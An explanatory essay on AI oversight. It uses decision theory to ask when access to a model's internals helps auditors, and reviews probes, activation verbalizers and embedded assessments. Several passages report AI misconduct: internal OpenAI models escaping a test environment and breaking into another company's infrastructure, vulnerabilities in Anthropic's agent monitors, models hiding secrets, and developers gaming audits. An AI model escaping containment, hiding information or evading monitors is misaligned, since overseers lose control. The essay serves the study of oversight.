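# When more access to a model's internals does not make an overseer better informed

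## What does an overseer of an AI model see, and what does it decide?

An overseer of an AI model judges the model and acts on that judgement. The overseer may be a safety team inside the company that built the model, an outside auditor, a government institute, or another AI system that monitors the model at work. It usually wants to know something nobody can observe directly, such as whether the model has a harmful behaviour that ordinary testing does not bring out. It then makes a simpler decision, either whether to release the model or whether to allow a particular action.

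Overseers differ widely in how much of a model they can inspect, and many researchers want them to see more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that access to a model's inner workings allows far more scrutiny than conversation with it. Someone who can read a model's internals can also read its answers, and so has everything an outsider has and more. This argument for more access holds under certain conditions, which decision theory can state exactly. Those conditions are easier to follow with some background on what access consists of and what makes an observation worth having.

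### Levels of access

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, come from training. To answer a question, the computer turns the text into numbers, passes them through the network layer by layer, and turns the result back into text. The numbers computed along the way, called activations, change with each input, while the weights stay the same.

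Casper and colleagues sort access by how much of the model an overseer can reach. With black-box access, the overseer can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, the overseer can see the weights, the activations and the gradients (numbers that show how a small change in a weight or an input would change the result), and can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the overseer chooses. Partial or "grey-box" access is anything in between, and could include the probabilities the model gave to each possible next word, or the activations from a few layers. One form of partial access lets the overseer run any procedure on the model through a controlled interface, but not copy the weights. For most auditing purposes, this is as good as having the weights.

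Documents about how a model was built fall outside this scale. Casper and colleagues call access to them "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, source code, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. An auditor who has the weights still needs these documents to review the training method, but cannot query the model with the documents alone.

The term "grey-box access" has no settled meaning. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator is typically a business that uses another company's model. It has the logs, the prompts and the record of the tools the model used, but no access to the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access. Readers therefore learn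 little from the term in an audit report unless the report also lists what the auditors could do.

An overseer's level of access depends mostly on who employs them. Internal teams may have full access, while outside researchers often rely on black-box queries, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Models with public weights, such as DeepSeek's, are the exception, since anyone with enough hardware can examine their internals. For other models, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user.

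That began to change in 2026 with embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first to March, when one staff member of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A second followed at OpenAI in July and August, after internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's infrastructure. The investigators had six days on site and could not query the model involved. In November OpenAI named four organisations as pilot assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). One of them is sending a team of six for four months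 (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). An embedded evaluator may learn a great deal about how a company works without ever seeing a model's activations, so "more access" can mean access to quite different things.

### What the overseer reads

Apart from the answer itself, the easiest thing to read is the reasoning trace, or "chain of thought", in which many current models work through a problem before they answer. The model outputs it like any other text, so it counts as black-box access wherever the developer shows it. Developers often don't, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it as a deeper form of access for that or a similar reason. A trace is useful only to the extent that the model does its thinking there. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving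 problems without writing its reasoning down.

Activations are harder to read. They are long lists of numbers with no labels, so researchers have built several kinds of tools to turn them into something a person can understand.

The simplest tool for reading a model's internals is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property from the model's activations. To build one, a researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, such as honest and deceptive statements, and fits weights that separate the two groups. On a new input, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get a single score, which covers only the property the probe was trained to detect.

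A sparse autoencoder doesn't require the overseer to choose a question in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that individual features will match recognisable things, such as a topic or a tone. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that tools of this sort "don't speak for themselves", so somebody still has to work out what each feature stands for.

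Verbalizers are language models that describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a kind that answers plain-English questions about activations from the model under study, which the researchers insert into the prompt in place of ordinary words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a verbalizer built from two models. One turns an activation into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate rebuild. It does not directly reward true descriptions, although the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used this tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release.

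### A decision under uncertainty

For an overseer, a probe's score, a verbalizer's sentence and a model's answer to a test question are all evidence about something else. Decision theory has a standard way of describing how such evidence bears on a choice, and a small example with invented figures can show all its parts.

An overseer must decide whether to release a new model. The model is either bad, meaning that it hides a harmful behaviour, or fine. This unknown fact is the *state*. From experience with similar models the overseer gives a probability of 0.1 to bad, and this starting probability is the *prior*. There are two possible *actions*, release and hold. The *loss* is the cost of each action in each state:

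| | Model is bad | Model is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 4 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 1 |

Holding back a good model wastes it, which counts as a loss of 1. Releasing a bad model counts as a loss of 4. Only the ratio between the two losses matters.

Let p be the overseer's probability that the model is bad. Releasing then has an expected loss of 4p, and holding has an expected loss of 1 − p. The two are equal when p = 0.2, so the overseer should hold the model whenever the probability of bad exceeds 0.2. With nothing to go on but the prior, p is 0.1 and the overseer releases. The expected loss is 4 × 0.1 = 0.40. (Holding would cost 0.90.)

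Now suppose that the overseer has black-box access and can run a behavioural test. The test flags 60% of bad models and 10% of fine ones. Its result is a *signal*, an observation whose probability depends on the state. In 1,000 models like this one, 100 would be bad and 900 fine, and the test would sort them as follows:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 60 | 40 | 100 |
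| Fine | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 flagged models 60 are bad, which is 40%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the head count. It multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the signal in that state, and divides by the total probability of the signal:

P(bad | flag) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40

P(bad | no flag) = (0.4 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.85 ≈ 0.047

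These are the *posteriors*, the probabilities after the overseer has taken the signal into account. The first is above 0.2 and the second is below it, so the overseer holds a flagged model and releases an unflagged one. In 1,000 cases, it mistakenly holds 90 fine models, with a loss of 1 each, and releases 40 bad ones, with a loss of 4 each. The expected loss per case is 0.09 × 1 + 0.04 × 4 = 0.25.

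Without the test it was 0.40. The difference, 0.15, is the *value of information* of the test. In general:

value of a signal = lowest expected loss without it − average, over its possible results, of the lowest expected loss given each result

The test is worth having because a flag changes what the overseer does, even though most flagged models are fine and the test misses four in ten bad models. A signal that never changes the action is worth nothing in this sense, however much it moves the probabilities. If the test flagged 30% of fine models instead of 10%, a flag would raise the probability of bad from 0.10 to about 0.18. The overseer would have learned something but would still release the model, so its loss would stay at 0.40.

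The same arithmetic limits the value of further access. A perfect signal would reduce the loss to zero, so an overseer who already has the original test, and faces a loss of 0.25, can gain at most another 0.25 from the weights, the activations or the developer's files. These values leave out the price of the signal. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, very roughly, that a limited audit through an ordinary interface costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that an audit with continuous white-box access would cost several million dollars a year.

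Real audits seldom come with an agreed table of losses. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, instead treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that the system complies with the law, and puts the burden of proof on whoever disputes it. The auditor then picks a threshold for the evidence, which determines how often a compliant system will fail the audit or a faulty one will pass. The behavioural test above would have a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 40%. To judge whether those rates are good enough, the auditor still needs the prior and the losses, even if only as guesses.

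### The argument for more access, as premises

White-box access gives the overseer a further signal on top of the behavioural test. The overseer updates on both signals and changes its action only where that lowers the expected loss under the new posterior. So it should do at least as well as without the access, and better whenever the new signal changes an action for good reason. Blackwell's theorem, a result in statistics from the early 1950s, makes this comparison between signals exact. Both sides of the dispute over how much access auditors should get can accept this reasoning, but it rests on five premises.

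1. **The new signal is not redundant.** It must say something about the state that the overseer's other signals do not. A probe that fires on exactly the models the behavioural test flags leaves the posteriors at 0.40 and 0.047.

2. **The overseer can compute with it.** The weights determine how the model will respond to every input, including the ones that set off a harmful behaviour. But a file of many billions of numbers does not change anyone's decision until somebody has extracted the relevant fact from it, with the time and computing power at hand.

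3. **The overseer interprets it correctly.** Bayes' rule needs the probability of the signal in each state, like the 60% and 10% of the behavioural test. Newer tools often come without such figures. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four verbalizers on the task of recovering a secret word that a model had learned but did not say. When they asked the verbalizers to state their own confidence as a number, the number was no use as a guide to whether the answer was right. Scoring each word on a list of candidates worked better, but an auditor can do that only if the possible answers are known in advance.

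4. **The overseer can ignore it at no cost.** If the signal turns out to be useless, the overseer must be no worse off than before. Time is the obvious difficulty. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, yet outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week, as Charnock and colleagues note in their taxonomy of access. Days that a small team spends on activations are days it does not spend on behavioural tests.

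5. **Those overseen do not respond.** The flag rates must stay what they were once the model, or the company that trains it, is under closer inspection. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know what a black-box test contains can change the model's answers on the test cases and leave the underlying flaw in place. A developer who knows which probe the auditor uses could try the same with the activations.

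## When is extra information guaranteed to help?

Two theorems support the argument for more access. David Blackwell's theorem compares two signals across every possible decision. I. J. Good's, from 1967, concerns one person who can look at free evidence before making one decision. Both apply to an ideal overseer, who knows how every signal relates to the state, works out the posteriors without effort and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. An extra signal never raises this overseer's expected loss, but whether it lowers that loss depends on the signal and the decision.

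### Garbling

Blackwell's comparison of signals starts from the idea of *garbling*. Signal B is a garbling of signal A if someone who sees only A could produce B by adding noise or dropping detail, without knowing the state. For example, a one-page summary of a log is a garbling of the log, and so is a smudged copy.

To make this exact, write a signal as a matrix with one row for each state and one column for each possible result. The behavioural test in the release decision has the rows (0.6, 0.4) for bad models and (0.1, 0.9) for fine ones. Suppose that a careless assistant passes on the test's results and reports the wrong one 20% of the time. The assistant's mistakes form a matrix as well, with a row for each true result and a column for each reported one. Multiplying the two gives the signal that reaches the overseer:

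```
     test (P)       assistant (M)     report (Q)
bad   0.6  0.4       0.8  0.2         0.56  0.44
fine  0.1  0.9   ×   0.2  0.8    =    0.26  0.74
```

The report flags 56% of bad models (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) and 26% of fine ones. In general, Q is a garbling of P if there is a matrix M, with no negative entries and with rows that add up to 1, such that

Q = PM, that is, Q(i, k) = Σⱼ P(i, j) × M(j, k)

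Here i is the state, j is a result of P, and k is a result of Q. The state does not appear in M. If the assistant made more mistakes about bad models than about fine ones, those mistakes would carry information of their own, and the report might no longer be a garbling.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is bad is 0.056 / 0.29 ≈ 0.193 after a reported flag and about 0.062 after a report of no flag. Both figures are closer to the prior of 0.10 than the test's own posteriors, 0.40 and 0.047, because adding noise pulls posteriors toward the prior. Since 0.193 is below the threshold of 0.2, an overseer who had only the report would release every model, and the loss would rise back to 0.40.

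No further processing can turn Q back into P, because the only matrix that would do so has entries of −0.33, which cannot be probabilities. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture with code, runs the same check on a signal with three possible results and a version of it that assigns the middle result to one of the other two at random. The code finds a matrix that converts the three-result signal into the two-result version, but none that reverses the conversion.

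### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling with decisions. For two signals P and Q about the same states, the following statements are equivalent:

- Q is a garbling of P.
- An ideal decision maker does at least as well with P as with Q in every decision problem, whatever the prior, the actions and the losses.

When these two statements hold, P ranks at or above Q in the *Blackwell order*. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell proved that the garbling statement implies the decision statement, but he could prove the converse only for two states, such as bad and fine. Seymour Sherman and Charles Stein then extended the converse to signals with finitely many results. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), Blackwell gave a new proof without that restriction.

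A garbling is never better than the original, because an overseer with the original can simulate the garbling. Suppose that Q = PM, and that one overseer sees the result of P while a rival sees the result of Q. The rival has a rule that assigns an action to each result of Q. The first overseer can use the result of P and the probabilities in M to draw an artificial result of Q, then apply the rival's rule to it. In every state, the artificial result has the same probabilities as the real one, so both overseers take each action equally often and have the same expected loss. The first overseer may also have a better rule, so P is at least as good as Q.

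The converse is harder to prove, because the proof has to derive a single matrix M from a fact about all possible decisions. Börgers (2023) proves it with a game in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*. One player picks losses for acting on each result of Q, and the other picks a garbling of P. The first player wants the garbled P to do worse than Q, and the second wants to prevent this. If P is at least as good as Q in every decision, then for any losses the first player picks, the second can find a garbling that does at least as well as Q. The game has an equilibrium, so some single garbling does at least as well as Q for every choice of losses. If this garbling made some result more likely than Q does in some state, the first player could win by attaching a loss only to that result in that state. So the garbled P never gives any result a higher probability than Q does. Since the probabilities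 in each row add up to 1, the garbled P and Q must be the same.

The argument for more access is that an overseer who has both the behavioural test and a new signal can always ignore the signal. The test alone is therefore a garbling of the pair, so the pair ranks at or above the test, however poor the new signal is.

The theorem also implies that a summary can't be more informative than the material it summarises. A verbalizer's description of an activation is a garbling of that activation, apart from anything the verbalizer learned about the model during its own training. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, apply the same reasoning to groups of language models that answer a question together. A majority vote discards how sure each model was, and a debate passes on only part of each model's information, so both are garblings of the models' pooled information.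 The researchers instead estimated the probability that each model gave to each answer and multiplied these probabilities across models. This method beat voting and debate on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Multiplying is exact only if the models' information is independent given the right answer. Models with overlapping training data make the result overconfident, so a panel of similar AI judges provides less information than its size suggests.

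### Good's theorem

Good's theorem addresses the philosophical question of why anyone should gather evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem to a puzzle that A. J. Ayer posed in 1957. A horse has one probability of winning given that a champion jockey rides it, and another given everything the bettor knows. Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the probability that uses more evidence if each is correct relative to its own evidence. Good replied with a proof that making a free observation before acting never lowers an agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had written down a similar result in the 1920s without publishing it, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in 1931.

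The release decision shows how the proof works. This table splits the expected loss of each action according to the result of the behavioural test:

| | Hold | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Not flagged | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Without the test, the overseer must choose one column and accept its total, so it releases and expects to lose 0.40. With the test it can choose separately in each row. It holds flagged models and releases the rest, for 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. Choosing row by row can never be worse than choosing a whole column, because the overseer could always pick the same column in every row. In symbols, with L(a, k) for the part of action a's expected loss that falls under result k:

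Σₖ minₐ L(a, k) ≤ minₐ Σₖ L(a, k)

The two sides are equal only if the same action is best in every row. Another signal splits each row into smaller rows, and this reasoning applies to them too.

The theorem also covers vague evidence, which does not establish any fact for certain. Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge* that the theorem holds if the agent trusts its future probabilities. For example, supposing that it will later assign a claim a probability of 70%, its present probability for that claim is also 70%.

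Other assumptions matter more. Skyrms points out that the agent must be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action, so an overseer that misreads its signals is not guaranteed to benefit from extra information. The observation must also leave the state and the available actions unchanged. His example comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. An auditor can mostly avoid this problem with software by experimenting on a copy.

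The evidence also has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, take to mean that getting it uses up no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. Few audits meet that standard. Even when the evidence is free, the act of looking can itself be evidence of a worse outcome. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a reliable predictor who has filled two boxes before an agent decides whether to look out of the window to check the weather. If the predictor expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. Without looking, it would take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will conclude that she foresaw this and take the black box, which by its present estimate is worth 50 cents. The agent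 therefore does better not to check the weather, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money. The requirement that those overseen do not respond to being seen rules out such cases.

Ahmed and Salow's counterexample doesn't involve a predictor. The hand of an unmarked clock points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59, and a glance is reliable only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the observer will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the number is even, and will lose. If the hand is at an even number, the observer will bet on odd and lose in the same way. Good's proof assumes that the possible observations don't overlap and that the agent knows which one it made. Here they overlap, and the observer can't work back to 53 because it doesn't know exactly what its evidence is. Philosophers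 dispute whether perception ever works like this. An overseer that reads a probe's score off a screen doesn't have this problem, but someone who forms a general impression of a page of verbalizer output might.

### Three claims about an extra signal

"More information is better" can mean at least three things, and each holds under different conditions:

1. An extra signal never makes an ideal overseer worse off.
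2. The old signal and the extra one together rank strictly above the old signal alone only if the extra signal is not redundant.
3. The extra signal lowers the expected loss in a particular decision only if it sometimes changes the action.

To see how they differ, suppose the overseer in the release decision keeps the behavioural test and also gets a probe on the model's activations. The overseer's initial loss is 0.25.

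In case A, the probe copies the test's verdict with 20% random flips. This could happen if its builders trained it to predict that verdict from the activations. Out of 10,000 models, the test flags 600 bad ones and 900 fine ones. The probe fires on 80% of each group, which makes 480 bad models and 720 fine ones. The share of bad models among them is still 40%, and it is also 40% among the flagged models on which the probe does not fire. Among unflagged models, the probability that a model is bad stays at 0.047 whether or not the probe fires. The probe is therefore redundant and the loss stays at 0.25, even though the overseer now has access to the model's internals and the probe does much better than chance at picking out bad models.

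In cases B and C, the probe makes its own mistakes: given the state, its result is independent of the test's. In case B it fires on 50% of bad models and 20% of fine ones. In case C it fires on 50% and 5%. Among 10,000 models, 1,000 of them bad, the results are as follows:

| Test | Probe | B: bad / fine | B: P(bad) | C: bad / fine | C: P(bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Fires | 300 / 180 | 0.625 | 300 / 45 | 0.870 |
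| Flagged | Does not fire | 300 / 720 | 0.294 | 300 / 855 | 0.260 |
| Not flagged | Fires | 200 / 1,620 | 0.110 | 200 / 405 | 0.331 |
| Not flagged | Does not fire | 200 / 6,480 | 0.030 | 200 / 7,695 | 0.025 |

Probe B changes every posterior probability. When it fires on a flagged model, for example, the probability that the model is bad rises from 0.40 to above 0.5. But whether or not the probe fires, the probability stays above the 0.2 threshold for flagged models and below it for unflagged ones. The overseer therefore makes the same decisions as it would with the test alone, and the loss stays at 0.25.

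Probe B would help if the loss from releasing a bad model were 9 instead of 4. The threshold would then be 0.1, so the overseer would hold an unflagged model on which the probe fired, and its loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.432. The probe doesn't help as long as releasing a bad model is between 2.4 and 8.1 times as bad as holding a fine one. That range is wide, so an overseer with only a rough idea of its losses could still work out that the probe wouldn't help.

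When Probe C fires on an unflagged model, the probability that the model is bad rises to 0.331, and the overseer holds it instead of releasing it. This happens to 605 models in 10,000. Of these, 200 are bad, so holding them avoids 800 units of loss, and 405 are fine, so holding them adds 405. The expected loss per model falls by 0.0395, from 0.25 to 0.2105. The probe still misses half of all bad models. It is useful because it rarely fires on fine ones, so a firing is enough evidence to justify holding a model despite a clean test result.

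Case B also shows that a signal can be worse than another without being redundant. Probe B alone is less informative than the test. Someone who had only the test could imitate the probe's rates by reporting "fires" for 74% of flagged models and 14% of unflagged ones, which gives 50% of bad models and 20% of fine ones. The real probe still adds information to the test because the two make different mistakes. Börgers defines the two ideas separately for this reason. One signal is more informative than another if it gives the decision maker at least the same opportunities on its own. It makes the other redundant if having both gives no more opportunities than having the first alone. Published hit rates and false alarm rates are enough to compare two tools, but finding out whether an overseer who already has one should get the other requires running both on the same models.

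### More access or different access

The guarantee applies when an overseer keeps all the information it had and receives more. Often, though, an overseer has to choose between sources. Suppose the overseer in the release decision can use only one of the behavioural test and probe C. The probe gives a loss of 0.245, slightly better than the test's 0.25. If the penalty for releasing a bad model were 9, the probe would give a loss of 0.495 and the test 0.45. The test is the better choice once that penalty exceeds 4.5.

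So neither the test nor probe C ranks above the other. Blackwell's 1951 paper gives a rule for signals with two possible results and two states. One signal ranks at or above another if its "yes" is at least as strong evidence for the state it points to and its "no" is at least as strong evidence against that state. The test is 6 times as likely to flag a bad model as a fine one, and probe C is 10 times as likely, so a flag from the probe is stronger evidence. A clean result is more reassuring from the test, which misses 40% of bad models, than from the probe, which misses 50%. The losses determine which of these advantages matters more.

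Blackwell's order is therefore *partial*, meaning that many pairs have no ranking. White-box access with few queries and black-box access with many usually have none. A week studying activations from a few hundred prompts could expose a mechanism that no answer reveals, while three months of automated questioning could find the one prompt that triggers a harmful behaviour. An auditor with either set of results could not produce the other by adding noise. White-box access ranks above black-box access only if it comes with at least as many queries. Even being inside the company does not guarantee any queries, as the investigation at OpenAI showed.

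Rankings become rarer as the overseer distinguishes more states. Blackwell gives an example with three states, which could represent a model with no flaw, a mild flaw or a severe flaw. One test flags these with probabilities 0, ½ and 1. It ranks above another yes-or-no test only if the other test's flag rate for mild flaws is exactly halfway between its rates for no flaw and severe flaws, so even a tiny change to one of those rates can break the ranking.

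An overseer that only chooses between two actions can rank somewhat more pairs of signals than the Blackwell order does. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2013) gives an example with three states where one signal is at least as good as another in every two-action decision, yet the Blackwell order does not rank it above the other. Adding a third option, such as releasing the model with restrictions, can make the other signal preferable.

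### Why the amount of information is not enough

Many pairs of signals are unranked, but information theory has a single number for how much a signal reveals about the state. *Entropy* measures uncertainty about the state in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in entropy from seeing the signal. A garbling of a signal never has more mutual information with the state than the original signal does.

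The reverse does not hold, as the release decision shows. At the prior of 0.1, the behavioural test provides 0.091 bits about whether a model is bad, and probe C provides 0.095. An overseer choosing by mutual information would always take the probe, even when the loss from releasing a bad model is 9 and the test is clearly better.

The gap can be much larger. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, construct an example with three states. It is easier to follow as a story about an audit. A model has no flaw, flaw 1 or flaw 2, and the team has time to prepare one patch. The right patch is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing. If there is no flaw, neither patch makes a difference. The team can use one of two detectors:

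| State | Probability | Detector X fires | Detector Y fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw | 3/8 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Flaw 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Flaw 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

Detector Y gives 0.66 bits of information about the state, while detector X gives only 0.31. With either detector, the team does best to patch flaw 2 when the detector fires and flaw 1 when it doesn't. The team prepares the right patch half the time with detector X, but only three times in eight with detector Y. Most of the information Y adds is about models with no flaw, where the choice of patch doesn't matter, but Y often confuses flaw 1 with flaw 2.

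The two detectors look identical to anyone who asks only whether flaw 2 is present, because both always fire when it is and fire a third of the time when it is not. They differ only when "not flaw 2" is split into its two parts. Two auditing tools with the same hit and false alarm rates for "harmful behaviour" could differ in the same way once somebody has to decide what to do about the behaviour. Rauh and colleagues add that a signal can carry more mutual information than another at every prior and still not rank above it.

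The Blackwell order takes decisions into account, but it also has problems as a measure of whether one observer, or one machine, knows more than another. Computation never moves a signal up the order, so a complete log of a model's activations ranks at or above every description, forecast or diagnosis that anyone could derive from it. By this standard, a hard disk that stores the log would "know" at least as much as an expert who had spent a year working out what the log meant. The order also counts a detail as useful if it would help in at least one conceivable decision. One can invent such a decision for almost any detail, so the order does little to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones. One could restrict the order to the decisions an overseer faces, or to the computations the overseer can carry out. But the same restrictions would also improve mutual information, so any improvement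 would come from the restrictions and not from the order.

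## What can a model's internals reveal that its behaviour does not?

A model's weights and the text it receives determine its activations, apart from small rounding differences. An overseer with the weights, the text and unlimited computing power could recompute the activations, and so would learn nothing from a log of them. If the model picks its words partly at random, the overseer also needs those words, which are in the transcript. An overseer who has only inputs and outputs may learn a lot from the same log, and even more from the weights.

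Whether activations are redundant therefore depends on what the overseer already has. It also depends on which state matters for the decision.

### The question the overseer is asking

Suppose a model misbehaves only after one particular phrase, out of ten million that a user might type. An overseer who tries 10,000 of them has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting the right one. The transcripts show how the model behaves on those 10,000 phrases, and the internals add nothing to that. But the weights also contain the information about whether any phrase at all sets off the behaviour, which the overseer will almost certainly not learn from the transcripts.

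An overseer could also do this without the weights by trying all ten million phrases. But testing a model's answers, however thoroughly, can't show what it could do after further training, because different weights can compute the same function. Two networks can answer every prompt identically and still change in different ways when fine-tuned.

In the release decision, out of every 1,000 models, the behavioural test passes 810 fine models and 40 bad ones, and flags 90 fine models and 60 bad ones. A signal from the internals can lower the loss only if it distinguishes some of the bad models that pass from the fine ones that pass, or some of the fine models that are flagged from the bad ones that are flagged.

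*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) applies the same idea to monitors that read activations. Such a monitor can outperform a reader of the transcript only on claims that cannot be settled from the transcript. Claims about what a model plans or intends are often of this kind. Overseers care most about these claims, but they are also the hardest to use in a test, because nobody has a reliable list of right answers.

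### Verbalizers and the input text

Researchers have often tested verbalizers on questions that can be answered from the transcript. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined what such tests can show. For each of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral, they had a copy of the model interpret the original's activations. The questions were about everyday facts. For example, the original might read a prompt about the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency from the activations.

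One verbalizer, called LIT, had been through fine-tuning on questions about activations and received those for the whole prompt. The other, Patchscopes, had no special training and received the activation at a single word or part of a word. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the text of the prompt and the question, with no activations. These are the average accuracies over six sets of questions:

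| | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Results varied by task. On Llama, LIT did better than text alone at naming athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse at naming the countries that foods come from (0.45 against 0.58). Overall, an overseer who had the prompt would have gained nothing from either verbalizer.

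A verbalizer could get these answers by reconstructing the prompt from the activations and then relying on general knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from the activations of one layer, then asked an ordinary copy of Llama the same questions about the reconstructed text. This copy scored 0.82 on currencies and 0.59 on foods, compared with LIT's 0.79 and 0.45, but LIT scored higher on athletes. The activations therefore contain enough of the prompt to account for most of LIT's success, although this doesn't prove that LIT works by reconstructing the prompt.

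Another experiment separated what the two models had learned. The researchers wrote biographies of fictional people, giving details such as each person's country and favourite food, and fine-tuned only the target model on them. In one version, the details fitted the stereotypes that go with each name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but the text-only model, which had never seen the biographies, scored 36% from the names alone. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. When they made up both the names and the details, LIT's accuracy was zero on every question, although the target model had learned the biographies. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled biographies, the verbalizer produced answers that matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned.

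The researchers also reversed the experiment, so that the verbalizer had learned the biographies and the target hadn't. A faithful verbalizer should have found nothing, but LIT gave the "right" answer between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer was still attributing facts to a model that had never encountered them.

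Two verbalizers mostly failed to recover the facts from the activations, and a common kind of test could not have exposed this failure. The activations may still have contained the facts. However, a simple probe on the activations did no better than LIT after both had been trained on biographies of this kind, so the facts may be hard for any tool to extract. The models were small, and most of the tasks were question answering.

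Better training helps somewhat. *Activation Oracles* repeated the experiment with shuffled biographies, using prompts that contained only a person's name. On open models, verbalizers with more varied training got about 14% of the details right, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they got 35% right. The extra correct answers must have come from what the target had learned, so the verbalizer did recover information from the internals. However, an overseer who could talk to the model didn't need the verbalizer, because the fine-tuned models gave the right answer over 80% of the time when the researchers asked them directly.

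Models that keep secrets are a fairer test of whether access to internals helps an overseer. *Activation Oracles* used three kinds, including one that gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The verbalizers matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three. That method simply had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives stronger evidence that a verbalizer can use more than the prompt. It applied one verbalizer, without retraining, to three copies of a model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. The verbalizer gave three different answers for identical text, which it could not have done by only reconstructing the text. Yet an overseer who played the guessing game with each copy would also get hints about the word, so the activations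 may add information to a single transcript but not to a longer conversation.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) still found it hard to tell whether a verbalizer was only recovering the input text. Their four changes to the training method improved the verbalizers' capabilities only marginally.

A verbalizer can also draw on the activations and still get the details wrong. Denamganaï tested this on a two-model verbalizer, using the model that rebuilds activations from descriptions as a stand-in for a human reader. He scored each account by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the real one. The verbalizer's own account scored higher than accounts of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent accounts containing one false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, which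 is hard to distinguish from chance. The stand-in had access to the real activation, which a human reader would not have. The false claims were all about the conversation, so an overseer could have checked them against the transcript, but false claims about the model's intentions would be harder to catch.

### Mahran's partition theory

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a general way to work out what another monitor could add. It describes each observer by which cases that observer can tell apart. Cases that look the same to an observer form a *cell*, and the cells together form the observer's *partition*. An observer with a finer partition can always work out which cell a coarser observer would see, but a coarser observer cannot do the reverse. This is close to Blackwell's comparison of signals, but without noise.

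A group of monitors can tell two cases apart if at least one of them can. Adding a monitor therefore lets the group distinguish more pairs of cases only if the new monitor can tell apart a pair that no existing monitor can.

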